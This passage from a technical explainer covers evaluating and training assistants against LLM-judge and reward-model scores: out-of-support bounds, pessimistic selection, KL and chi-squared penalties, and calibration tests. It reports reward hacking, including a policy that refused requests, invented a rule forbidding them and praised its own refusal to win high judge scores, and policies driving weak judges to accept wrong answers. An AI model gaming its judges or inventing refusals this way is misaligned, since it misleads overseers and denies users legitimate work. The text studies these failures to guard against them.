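The company now has a useful result for most of its questions without assuming anything about outcomes above 0.80. Account questions remain almost completely uncertain. Reporting both rows shows readers that the estimand has changed and where the uncertainty comes from.

### Bounds from the shape of the curve

The team can narrow the interval for all questions by assuming something about how the outcome depends on the score, for example that the curve never decreases. Answers scoring above 0.80 then have a mean outcome of at least 0.70, the curve's value at 0.80. The policy value is at least 0.42 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.63, and the upper bound stays at 0.72.

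The point estimate from clipped isotonic regression was also 0.63. Treating it as a lower bound, or even as cautious, requires assuming that the curve is non-decreasing.

Another option is to limit the slope. A function is *L-Lipschitz* if its values at two points never differ by more than L times the distance between them:

|f(s) − f(t)| ≤ L × |s − t|.

With L = 1, the outcome can change by at most 0.10 between scores of 0.80 and 0.90. The out-of-range answers score 0.90 on average, so μ_out is between 0.60 and 0.80, and the policy value is between 0.60 and 0.66. The table also includes larger slopes, for scores spread evenly between 0.80 and 1.

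| Assumption above 0.80 | μ_out | Policy value |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes between 0 and 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.42 to 0.72 |
| Slope at most 3 | 0.40 to 0.93 | 0.54 to 0.70 |
| Slope at most 2 | 0.50 to 0.89 | 0.57 to 0.69 |
| Slope at most 1 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.66 |
| Never decreasing | 0.70 to 1 | 0.63 to 0.72 |
| Never decreasing, slope at most 1 | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.63 to 0.66 |

In the damaging case described earlier, μ_out is 0.40 and the policy value is 0.54. Assuming a non-decreasing curve rules this case out, and so does assuming a slope of at most 1. Both assumptions favour the new assistant because they exclude the possibility the company should worry about, which is that high scores partly reflect flattery or false confidence. They are reasonable for a judge that makes only random errors, but much harder to defend if the new assistant was trained or selected for its scores.

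All these intervals depend on the 0.42, which is valid only if the calibration holds for the new assistant's answers scoring up to 0.80. If the new assistant's true outcomes are 0.05 below the calibration at every score in that range, the lower bound on the policy value with a slope of at most 1 falls from 0.60 to 0.55, and the new assistant might be worse than the old one.

### Smoothness bounds with several inputs

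Khan and colleagues developed the slope assumption into a general method for evaluating a policy from another policy's records. It accepts any number of inputs and any measure of distance d between them. The analyst fits a curve f to the labelled cases. The lowest possible mean outcome at an uncovered point x is then

max over labelled cases j of [f(xⱼ) − L × d(x, xⱼ)],

or zero if that is higher. In other words, each labelled case sets a floor that drops with distance, and the highest floor counts. The upper bound uses the lowest of the ceilings f(xⱼ) + L × d(x, xⱼ). Averaging the floors and ceilings over the uncovered cases and adding the contribution of the covered region gives the interval for the policy value.

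Khan and colleagues prove that each uncovered point can be bounded separately, even though the slope limit also applies between uncovered points. The floor drops with distance from a covered point, and a route through another uncovered point is never shorter than the direct one, so it can't give a higher floor. Computing time then grows with n², whereas a general linear programme could take n⁵. The shortcut also works when the outcome has a known range. It fails for some combinations of assumptions, and Khan and colleagues give an example with two inputs in which a slope limit and a non-decreasing curve interact.

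In theory, the bounds are the narrowest that the assumption allows, but estimating them well takes a lot of data when there are many inputs. Khan and colleagues prove that, with n data points and k inputs, the typical error of the estimated bound can't shrink faster than n^(−1/(k+2)). Halving the error therefore takes at least 8 times as much data with one input and at least about 1,000 times as much with eight. They leave confidence intervals for these bounds to future work.

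Khan and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. The first contained 1,299 yeast proteins, each described by eight measurements and belonging to one of four classes. A policy guesses a protein's class and gets an outcome of 1 if it is right. The old policy never guessed a class that a statistical model gave a probability below 0.05, while the new one sometimes did. They drew samples of up to 10,000 cases from these data and checked whether the interval contained the true value, within a tolerance of 0.01.

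| Slope limit L | Samples in which the fitted curve obeyed the limit | Intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 100% | 98.4% |
| None (Manski) | 100% | 99.2% |

With 10,000 cases and a slope limit of 1 or 2, the fitted curve was usually too steep even where there were labels, so no bounds existed. Data can therefore show that a slope limit is too low. A limit of 5 is so weak that knowing one protein's outcome gives no information about the outcome of another that differs by 0.2 in a single measurement.

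The second test used clicks on Yahoo's front page from one hour in May 2009, when the site showed each visitor a random article from a fixed pool. Khan and colleagues simulated an old policy that showed only the more promising half of the articles to visitors with a low value of one trait. The new policies applied this rule to fewer visitors, so some visitors would see articles that the old policy never showed to people like them. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of cases fell outside the overlap. For comparison, Khan and colleagues estimated each new policy's value from the original random data.

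With L = 1, the intervals were 91.5% narrower than Manski's for the new policy closest to the old one and 73.5% narrower for the most distant. This is a good result for an assumption that allows two visitors at opposite ends of one trait to differ by the full range of the outcome. Part of the gain comes from Manski's bounds being loose here, because they allow for every uncovered visitor to click when only a few percent of visitors do. A fitted model's plain predictions overestimated the new policies' values, and the intervals widened as those predictions got worse. With larger L, the intervals consistently overlapped the confidence interval from the random data.

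### Choosing the slope limit

Khan and colleagues suggest starting from the decision and asking how smooth the curve would have to be to support it, rather than fixing L in advance. For example, if Yahoo wanted a click rate of at least 4.5% before adopting one of the new policies, L would have to be at most 0.5. People who know the site could then discuss whether that is plausible.

For the two assistants, the lower bound on the policy value is 0.63 − 0.03 × L, for L up to 3.5. It stays above the old assistant's 0.58 as long as L is below 1.67. To conclude that the new assistant is better, the team would have to be confident that the mean outcome falls by no more than 0.17 for every 0.10 increase in the score. The curve's slope is about 1 within the labelled range, so L must be at least about 1. But as Khan and colleagues note, the outcome may vary much more sharply outside the overlap, so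 the observed slope doesn't set an upper limit on L.

The observed slope also depends on how the team fits the curve. Khan and colleagues recommend smooth fits because a curve with steps satisfies only a very high slope limit. Isotonic regression produces such steps. With 600 labels between 0.70 and 0.80, neighbouring scores are less than 0.0002 apart, so a step of 0.02 between two of them has a slope above 100. With a limit that high, the bounds are practically the same as Manski's.

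Changing the scale of the score can cause the opposite error, a bound that is too narrow. In Landesberg and Narayan's two-stage calibration, every answer beyond the labelled range gets the top rank, so its distance from the best labelled answer is zero. A slope limit on ranks then gives a single value, with no uncertainty, for 30% of the answers. The team should measure distance on a scale where equal steps plausibly mean similar changes in quality, which is not true of the old answers' ranks.

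### Refusing policy values but reporting rankings

Landesberg and Narayan let the evaluator report rankings and bounds even when their gate blocks an estimate of a policy's value. Withholding the estimate and giving bounds is sensible, but the missing labels often leave the ranking undetermined as well as the value.

In the example, the old assistant's value of 0.58 lies inside the widest interval for the new one, 0.42 to 0.72. Without further assumptions, the new assistant could be up to 0.14 better or up to 0.16 worse. Software that compares the clipped estimate of 0.63 with the old value would rank the new assistant first, but that ranking depends on an estimate the evaluator has just declined to report. If the team accepts a non-decreasing curve or a slope of at most 1, the new assistant does rank first, and the team can also report an interval for its value.

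Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge elsewhere that rankings can invert when the calibration's bias differs between policies. Their calibration overestimated the value of their deliberately unhelpful policy by 0.31, but they defend its ranking by giving its corrected value as about 0.48, well below the other policies' 0.75. If 0.48 is the corrected value, the uncorrected estimate was 0.79, which would have ranked the unhelpful policy first. Since their method ordered over 90% of pairs correctly, 0.48 is more likely the uncorrected estimate, which would make the true value about 0.17. Either way, they could check the ranking only because they had labels for the unhelpful policy's answers. The error also came from inaccurate calibration rather than from scores outside the labelled range, so it provides little evidence about rankings when scores fall outside that range.

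Rankings are sometimes easier to determine than values, because errors that two policies share cancel out. Suppose the team also tests a third assistant. Its in-range answers contribute 0.44 to its value, and 25% of its answers score above 0.80, with the same distribution of scores there as the new assistant's. If the outcome curve above 0.80 is unknown but the same for both, the new assistant's lead is

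(0.42 − 0.44) + (0.30 − 0.25) × μ_out = −0.02 + 0.05 × μ_out.

This lies between −0.02 and 0.03, whereas with separate curves it could be anywhere from −0.27 to 0.28. Which assistant is better still depends on whether μ_out is above 0.40, but choosing the wrong one would lower the value by at most 0.03. If both assistants had 30% of their answers out of range, the unknown part would cancel. So ranking two new policies with similar scores can be reasonable even when neither value is known, provided that neither has learned to exploit the judge in a way the other hasn't. The unknown part doesn't cancel in a comparison with the old assistant, which has no answers above 0.80, and the company needs that comparison to decide whether to switch.

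An evaluator can report the interval for the difference and the condition under which the ranking holds. In this example, the new assistant is better if its out-of-range answers have a mean outcome above 0.53. A company that has to decide without more labels could compare the largest possible loss from each choice. Switching could lower the mean outcome by up to 0.16, and staying could forgo a gain of up to 0.14. If the company wants to keep its largest possible loss small, it would stay with the old assistant by a narrow margin.

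## Penalising out-of-support mass when choosing or training a policy

A team usually tries many versions of a new assistant and keeps the one with the highest estimate. This makes errors outside the labelled range more harmful, because a version can be chosen either because it is good or because the calibration overrates many of its answers.

Suppose the team tests versions that differ only in how often they score above 0.80. Their in-range answers have a mean outcome of 0.60, and clipped isotonic regression predicts 0.70 for everything above the range. With an out-of-support mass of p, the estimated policy value is

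0.60 × (1 − p) + 0.70 × p = 0.60 + 0.10 × p,

so the version with the most unsupported answers always wins. If those answers really have a mean outcome of 0.40, the true value is 0.60 − 0.20 × p, and the estimates rank the versions in exactly the wrong order.

Picking the version with the highest estimate introduces bias even if the predictions are right on average. Suppose ten versions all have a true value of 0.58, and the calibration's error on a version's out-of-range answers is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.15. Five versions have 30% of their answers out of range, so their estimates are typically off by 0.045. The other five have 3% out of range, so theirs are typically off by 0.0045. The version with the highest estimate comes from the first group about 95% of the time, and its estimate is about 0.05 too high on average.

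Sachdeva and colleagues prove that when a team chooses a policy by inverse propensity scoring (IPS) and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the chosen policy can fall short of the best one by as much as the largest out-of-support mass among the candidates, even with unlimited data. In their example, outcomes run from −1 to 0, a good policy has a value of −0.1 and a bad one has a value of −0.7. The bad policy takes unsupported actions 60% of the time. If each of those actions has an outcome of −1, together they contribute −0.6 to the policy's value, but IPS counts them as 0. The bad policy then also appears to be worth −0.1, and the team can't tell the two policies apart from the data.

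### Choosing by a lower bound

The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which means choosing the policy with the highest lower bound on its value instead of the highest estimate. Let L(π) be a number that the value of policy π can't fall below, and let π̂ be the policy with the highest L. For any other candidate π,

V(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π), and therefore V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π) − L(π).

The loss from choosing π̂ instead of π is at most the gap between π's value and its lower bound. This gap is small for the reference policy, which has plenty of labels, so the pessimistic choice can't be much worse than the reference policy. Choosing by the estimate gives no such guarantee, because the chosen policy's value may be far below its estimate.

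In the running example, the new assistant's estimate is 0.63, but its worst case is 0.42. That is below the old assistant's 0.58, so the company keeps the old assistant.

A milder rule subtracts a penalty of λ for each unit of out-of-support mass:

penalised figure = estimated policy value − λ × p.

Setting λ = 0.70 again gives the worst case, 0.63 − 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.42. The new assistant's penalised estimate falls below the old assistant's 0.58 once λ exceeds (0.63 − 0.58)/0.30, or about 0.17. A penalty of λ is equivalent to assuming that the unsupported answers have a mean outcome of 0.70 − λ, so at this threshold the assumed mean is 0.53, which makes the two assistants equally good. If a team has already agreed on a limit L for the curve's slope, it can set λ to 0.10 × L, because the out-of-range answers lie 0.10 beyond the labels on average. This holds as long as the limit doesn't push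 any outcome below zero.

Under pessimism, a new assistant can still rank above the old one. Suppose the team also has a lightly revised version. Only 5% of its answers score out of range, and the rest have a mean outcome of 0.62.

| Assistant | Out-of-support mass | Estimate | With λ = 0.20 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0% | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| Lightly revised | 5% | 0.624 | 0.614 | 0.589 |
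| New | 30% | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.420 |

The new assistant has the highest estimate, but the revised one scores highest under either penalty. It avoids most of the new assistant's exposure to unlabelled answers, and its estimated value is 0.006 lower. Its worst case is only 0.009 better than the old assistant. That margin is about the size of the sampling error, which a real lower bound would also have to allow for.

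### Learning from records with missing actions

Sachdeva and colleagues compared several ways of learning a policy when the old policy never took some actions. Action restriction, described earlier, forbids these unsupported actions. *Conservative extrapolation* assumes they have the lowest possible outcome, and *regression extrapolation* predicts their outcomes with a model fitted to the records. *Policy restriction* allows unsupported actions but limits their total probability to a chosen level κ.

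The limit is easy to enforce because the average importance weight equals 1 − p, apart from sampling error, where p is the policy's out-of-support mass. Adding a constant c to every recorded outcome therefore raises the IPS estimate by c × (1 − p), or c − c × p. The first term is the same for every policy, so the shift penalises a policy by c per unit of out-of-support mass. The researchers only had to shift the outcomes, run the usual learning method and check how much out-of-support mass the resulting policy had.

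The researchers tested this by turning two ordinary datasets into records of decisions. With CIFAR10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, the action was to name a class and the outcome was 1 if it was correct. With a dataset of credit-card transactions, they used 20 of the 28 features as the input and the other eight as the outcomes of eight possible actions. This gave them outcomes on a continuous scale, though the task is unrelated to detecting fraud. They trained a neural network as the old policy and set every probability below 0.01 to zero. They varied the share of missing actions by concentrating the network's probabilities on its most likely actions.

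| Method | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Action restriction | Poor, probably because it often removes the best action | Must compute the old policy's probabilities every time it runs |
| Conservative extrapolation | Usually better than action restriction, worse than the others | Must consider all unsupported actions in training, or a sample of them |
| Regression extrapolation | Usually better than conservative extrapolation | The same, plus a model whose bias is unknown |
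| Policy restriction | Among the best on both datasets | Needs a choice of κ, but no outcome model |

Policy restriction classified 88.4% of the photographs correctly when 43% of actions were unsupported, and still classified 84.7% correctly when 81% were. Doubly robust estimation, which uses model predictions for the missing actions, did about as well. But hiding some input features from the outcome model made the methods that relied on it substantially worse, while policy restriction was unaffected. The researchers recommend policy restriction for practical use, especially if the outcome model may be wrong.

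The good results for regression probably don't carry over to the two assistants. If the old policy never took an action for one photograph, it presumably often took that action for similar photographs, so the model had relevant outcomes to learn from. But the assistants' data has no labels for answers scoring above 0.80 on any question.

The researchers' method for choosing the penalty has a similar limitation. When the application didn't determine κ, they assumed that unsupported actions are about as good as the rarest supported ones. This seems reasonable for recommendations, where systems tend to avoid bad items. But the old assistant's rarest scores are its lowest, between 0.20 and 0.30, and outcomes at those scores are of little use for predicting the outcomes of answers scoring 0.90.

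### Training against a reward model

Training a language model against a score is selection on a much larger scale. Developers often collect people's choices between pairs of answers, fit a *reward model* that predicts those choices, and train the policy to raise the predicted reward. The predicted reward is the proxy score, and training moves the policy towards whatever answers score highly.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how the true reward changes as a policy is optimised against a proxy. Human labels would have been too expensive, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model took the place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers fitted smaller proxy models to those labels. They optimised a policy against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with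 the highest proxy reward.

They measured the distance from the initial policy by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average of log(π′/π₀) over the new policy's outputs. With d for its square root, the gain in gold reward followed

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d),

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d),

where α and β are fitted constants. The first term is the real improvement, and the β term is the loss from optimising too far. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so this corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. The researchers proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

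*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) attributes the β term mainly to answers moving outside the reward model's training data. Larger proxy models and more comparisons reduced the resulting fall in true reward, although proxies fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on people's choices.

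How far a policy can usefully move depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a simple model in which the answers' true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about any others, whose expected reward stays at the average. A policy's gain is therefore limited to roughly that of the best of 2M random answers, which is σ × √(2 log 2M). A policy with a KL divergence of K also can't gain more than σ × √(2K), so the smaller limit applies.

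These limits grow very slowly. Going from 1,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit from 3.9σ to 5.2σ, if all the comparisons are relevant to the prompt. The sensible KL budget also grows only with the logarithm of M, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by about 2.3 units. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, Aouad and colleagues found that √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain for their smallest proxy. Using log M instead explained 99.0%, so the results are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. The model also treats unlabelled answers as average, whereas optimisation may favour worse ones. It therefore limits how much a policy can gain but does not predict how far its quality can fall.

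### Judges used in training

Two studies from 2026 show that the problem persists when a language-model judge gives the reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. The largest judge that did not reason before scoring agreed closely with the gold judge on ordinary answers, at 0.88 where 1 is perfect agreement. Most policies trained against judges of this kind eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed this fall but did not prevent it.

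When the training judges reasoned before scoring, the gold score rose along with the training score. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that one policy had learned to refuse the request, invent a rule forbidding it, and then praise its own refusal. The gold judge gave these answers high scores, and so did GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark, where the policy beat the comparison model in about 90% of creative-writing tasks. This weakens all the experiments that use a model as the gold standard, including the scaling curves above, because if a policy learns to exploit both the training judge and the gold judge, the measured gold reward can keep rising while the real quality falls.

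*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) avoided this difficulty by using school mathematics problems with known answers. When a weak judge of about 1 billion parameters assessed a small policy's answers, the share it accepted rose from 62% to 100%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 2%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. The 7-billion-parameter judge also accepted a solution from a larger policy that was correct until the last step, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

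A control run that rewarded correct answers directly raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5 percentage points but brought the smaller one no clear gain, so the judge only partly explains why the smaller policy didn't improve. It is harder to attribute the drops in accuracy under weak judges to causes other than the judge, since the smaller policy's accuracy was 32% after the control run.

Wang describes this as the policy exploiting wrong answers that the judge would have accepted from the start. Training made these high-scoring wrong answers much more common, which changed the relation between score and outcome inside the labelled range. A penalty that applies only to scores above the old maximum would miss this change.

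### What the penalties measure

Developers can also penalise a policy during training for moving outside the reference data. The common penalties use different definitions of "outside". In the table, r is the proxy reward, W is the importance weight π′/π₀, and E is an average over the new policy's outputs.

| Penalty | What training maximises | What the penalty measures |
|---|---|---|
| KL | E[r] − λ × E[log W] | Distance from the reference policy, on a logarithmic scale |
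| Chi-squared | E[r] − λ × E[W] | How much the reward model's errors can grow under the new policy |
| Behaviour-supported | Expected reward, with the lowest possible value for unsupported tokens | Whether the reward model's training data support each token in its context |

The KL penalty is the standard choice, but its logarithm means that it only weakly penalises outputs that were extremely rare under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain kind of answer once in a million times, and the new policy produces it 10% of the time. The KL divergence is then about 1.1, which is less than it would be for choosing the best of ten answers from the reference policy, even though probably nobody has labelled any answers of this kind.

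*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training earlier. The penalty didn't raise the gold reward at any distance, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Liu and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with their largest non-reasoning judge, and the gold score fell at every weight.

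Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a chi-squared penalty is a better measure of uncertainty. The reason follows from importance weighting. The reward model's average error under the new policy equals its weighted average error under the reference policy, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

size of the average error under π′ ≤ √C × (typical error under π₀),

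where C = E[W] and the typical error is the root mean square. C is 1 if the policies are identical, and it is also roughly the factor by which weighting cuts the effective sample size. If the typical error is 0.05 and C is 1.5, the average error under the new policy can't exceed 0.061. For the policy that makes one-in-a-million answers common, C is about 10,000 and the limit is 5, which is useless for outcomes between 0 and 1. The chi-squared penalty would be about 10,000 × λ, so training would avoid such a policy.

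Adding a chi-squared term to the KL penalty also keeps the policy much closer to the reference policy. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty alone can make some outputs about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely as the reference policy does. With the chi-squared term, the factor is only about 11, up to a constant.

Huang and colleagues turn this combined penalty into a method called χPO, which changes one line of a common algorithm for training directly on people's choices. They prove that with n comparisons and a suitable λ, the learned policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most a constant times

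√(C* × log N / n),

where C* is the value of C for the comparison policy and N is the number of policies the method can choose from. Like the pessimistic rule, this depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy. Standard methods need data that cover every policy they might choose. The guarantee has practical limits, because the constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and Huang and colleagues don't know how to find the best λ from data.

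Both penalties measure distance from a reference policy, but the reward model may not be accurate near that policy, because its training data may come from other models. A policy can therefore stay close to the reference policy and still leave the data, or move far from it and stay within the data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures support in the data directly. Its reward model also learns to predict the next token in its own training texts. If the model gives a token no probability in a certain context, the training method extrapolates conservatively by assigning that token the lowest possible value. The values of supported tokens stay the same.

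In the experiments, a gold model labelled the data and three smaller models served as proxies. When the policy's answers contained only supported tokens, a proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons. For answers with unsupported tokens, agreement dropped to 58.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The new method reached the highest gold reward with all three proxies. Its policies also kept improving at KL distances where policies trained with a KL penalty were already getting worse.

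This is good evidence for looking at the data rather than the distance alone, but the proxy was still wrong on about a quarter of comparisons with fully supported answers, and a policy can learn to exploit those errors. An answer made of ordinary tokens can also make a claim or argument that no training text contained. Dai and colleagues add that some prompts may be so unfamiliar that no answer to them is supported.

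### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward despite a KL penalty, while being no more useful than the initial policy.

Suppose an answer from the initial policy has a 1/t² chance of a reward error above t. One answer in 10¹² then has an error above a million. If the new policy gives such answers a probability of 0.1%, its average reward rises by at least 1,000, but its KL divergence from the initial policy is only about 0.02. The other 99.9% of its answers are as before, so users notice almost no change. This would not work with normally distributed errors, because the probability of an error of size t falls so quickly that the KL divergence grows faster than the reward.

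The paper's measurements of reward models were consistent with light-tailed errors, and the paper proves that when errors are light-tailed, weakening the KL penalty leads to ever more useful policies. On a judge's scale from 0 to 1, 0.1% of answers can raise the average score by at most 0.001. The extreme case therefore probably does not occur in current training, although the paper warns that future reward sources could be heavy-tailed.

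But a KL penalty can fail even without heavy tails, as it did with Liu and colleagues' judges, whose scores couldn't exceed 9. The light-tail result assumes that errors don't depend on quality in a harmful way, and a policy that has learned to flatter the judge breaks that assumption. A chi-squared penalty would prevent the failure in the heavy-tailed example, where C is about a million, but it can't correct the judge's frequent errors on ordinary answers, because a policy can exploit those without moving far from the reference policy.

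### Blocked improvements and misleading figures

Every penalty of this kind also blocks real improvements. If the new assistant's out-of-range answers have a mean outcome of 0.80, the assistant's true value is 0.66, and a company that keeps the old assistant gives up 0.08. If their mean outcome is 0.40, keeping the old assistant avoids a loss of 0.04. If these were the only two possible cases, a company that wanted the best average result should switch unless it thought the bad case was at least twice as likely as the good one.

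This is a good argument against using the worst case when the team has evidence about how the judge behaves at high scores. The team could then set λ from a realistic estimate of the error instead of from an outcome of 0. The argument is weaker for an assistant trained or selected for its scores. Pessimism also makes more sense if a bad switch would be hard to reverse. The penalty is only a substitute for labels, so a team that can label new outputs between training rounds can relax it as they collect more labels.

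Reporting a penalised figure as the policy's value would be a mistake. In the table of three assistants, the new one's figure of 0.57 is its value only if its unsupported answers have a mean outcome of 0.50, and the team did not base the penalty on that assumption. A reader who took 0.57 as an estimate would conclude that the new assistant is 0.01 worse than the old one, when the labels show only that its value is between 0.42 and 0.72. The team can report that interval and the out-of-support mass, and explain separately that it kept the old assistant because it applied a penalty of 0.20.

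## Testing the calibration on labelled outputs of the new policy

A penalty protects the company from calibration errors but doesn't show whether there are any. To find out, the team has to label some of the new policy's own outputs. Those labels can reveal calibration errors both at scores that nobody had labelled before and at familiar scores that now go with better or worse answers. The out-of-range share shows how many scores are unfamiliar before anyone labels anything, but no summary of the scores can show whether answers that score 0.75 are now better or worse than before.

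### The mean residual and its test

An output's *residual* is its outcome minus its calibrated prediction, Y − f(S). Its mean over the new policy's outputs equals the plug-in estimate's error, V(π′) − E[f(S)], and transport is the condition that this mean is zero. The identity needs no assumption about the judge, the curve or the support. A negative mean residual means that the estimate is too high. Both failures contribute to it:

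E[Y − f(S)] = (1 − p) × r_in + p × r_out,

where r_in and r_out are the mean residuals inside and outside the labelled range. In the running example, suppose the calibration is right up to 0.80, but answers above 0.80 have a mean outcome of 0.40 where the flat curve predicts 0.70. The mean residual is then 0.30 × (−0.30) = −0.09, the difference between the estimate of 0.63 and the true 0.54. An assistant whose answers were 0.09 worse than predicted at every score would have the same mean residual.

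Landesberg and Narayan base a test on this identity:

1. Draw a random sample of the new policy's outputs and label them. They suggest 50 to 200 labels per policy.
2. Subtract the calibrated prediction from each label.
3. Divide the mean of these residuals by its standard error to get a t-statistic.
4. Refit the calibration several times, leaving out a different part of its labels each time, and add the resulting variation to the standard error.
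5. Reject the calibration for this policy if the p-value is below 0.05 divided by the number of policies tested.

Suppose 100 labels give a mean residual of −0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error is 0.03, or 0.032 if the calibration adds an uncertainty of 0.01. With the larger standard error, the t-statistic is −2.8 and the p-value is about 0.005, so the calibration fails the test. The labels used in the test must not have been used to fit the calibration, because isotonic regression makes the residuals average exactly zero on the labels it is fitted to.

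After a failure, Landesberg and Narayan advise refitting the calibration on the new policy's labels or relying on those labels alone. They also mention adding the mean residual to the estimate, but recommend against reporting this corrected estimate by default because it corrects only the mean. That seems too strict here, since the policy value is a mean. The correction is a form of prediction-powered inference, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that such estimates are unbiased when the labelled outputs are a random sample. In the example, the corrected estimate is 0.63 − 0.09 = 0.54, with a 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.60. This removes the bias, but the interval still includes the old assistant's 0.58.

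### Policies that passed and policies that failed

In the Arena experiment, Landesberg and Narayan tested the calibration fitted on Llama 3.3 70B on four policies, with a quarter of the outputs labelled and a threshold of 0.0125. The calibration passed for the clone, the model with the parallel-universes prompt and the larger Llama model. It failed for the policy told to confuse and mislead users, where the mean residual was −0.31.

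We can learn little about ordinary policies from that failure. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3, about ten labels are usually enough to detect a bias of 0.31, and no company would consider releasing such an assistant. The three passes are more relevant, although all three policies are closely related to the reference policy. Another limitation is that GPT-5 supplied the outcomes using the same instructions as the judge, so the documentation of *CJE* calls this a model-reference study rather than human validation. If both models overrate the same kind of answer, the residuals won't show it.

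The second experiment used MBPP, a set of short programming exercises in which unit tests determine whether a program is correct. GPT-4o was the reference policy, and GPT-4o mini was the judge and predicted the probability that a program would pass. The last column of the table shows the pass rate the calibration must have predicted, calculated by subtracting the mean residual from the true pass rate.

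| Policy | True pass rate | Mean residual | Calibrated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (reference) | 87.4% | | |
| GPT-4o, expert prompt | 87.2% | passed | |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 87.4% | passed | |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.9% | −0.065 | 87.4% |
| Deliberately buggy | 56.0% | −0.280 | 84.0% |

Landesberg and Narayan attribute GPT-4o mini's failure to the model judging its own work, and warn against letting a model do so without a test. But the pass rates suggest that the failure came from a judge that, by their account, barely distinguishes correct code from incorrect code. A calibration fitted to such a judge predicts roughly the reference policy's average for everything. The calibrated estimate for GPT-4o mini is the reference policy's own pass rate, which misses all of the 6.5-point drop. Such a calibration would fail the test for any policy with a clearly different pass rate, whoever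 wrote the programs. It would pass for the two prompted versions of GPT-4o because their pass rates are within 0.2 points of the reference. Self-preference may have contributed, but this comparison can't show that without a second judge.

For the buggy policy, Landesberg and Narayan point to sparse labels. The policy had 31% of its scores below the reference policy's tenth percentile, where only a tenth of the reference outputs lie. Sparse labels are probably not the whole explanation. Even if all those programs failed and the calibration predicted 0.87 for each, they would contribute 0.31 × 0.87 = 0.27 to the error of 0.28. Many programs with familiar scores were probably wrong too. For the misleading Arena policy, Landesberg and Narayan give no such percentage. They say that the judge overrates adversarial answers, which would change what familiar scores mean.

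### When the share of good outputs changes

A calibration can fail even if the judge treats both policies' outputs in exactly the same way. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, whoever wrote them. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an accepted answer is good depends on how many good answers there were to begin with:

half of the answers are good: 0.50 × 0.80 / (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.20) = 0.80

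a fifth of the answers are good: 0.20 × 0.80 / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.50

A calibration fitted on the first policy predicts 0.80 for accepted answers and 0.20 for rejected ones. The judge accepts 32% of the second policy's answers, so the policy's estimated value is 0.32 × 0.80 + 0.68 × 0.20 = 0.39, almost twice the true 0.20. The true value fell by 0.30, but the estimate fell by only 0.11. In general, when the judge's error rates stay fixed, the change in the estimate equals the true change multiplied by the squared correlation between verdict and outcome under the reference policy, here 0.36. The estimate for a new policy is therefore too close to the old policy's value, especially when the judge is weak, and understates improvements as well as declines.

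The *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which epidemiologists developed to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, avoids this. It uses the judge's sensitivity q₁, the share of good answers it accepts, and its specificity q₀, the share of bad answers it rejects:

estimated share of good answers = (share accepted + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

For the second policy this gives (0.32 + 0.80 − 1)/0.60 = 0.20, which is correct. The denominator, *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers equally often.

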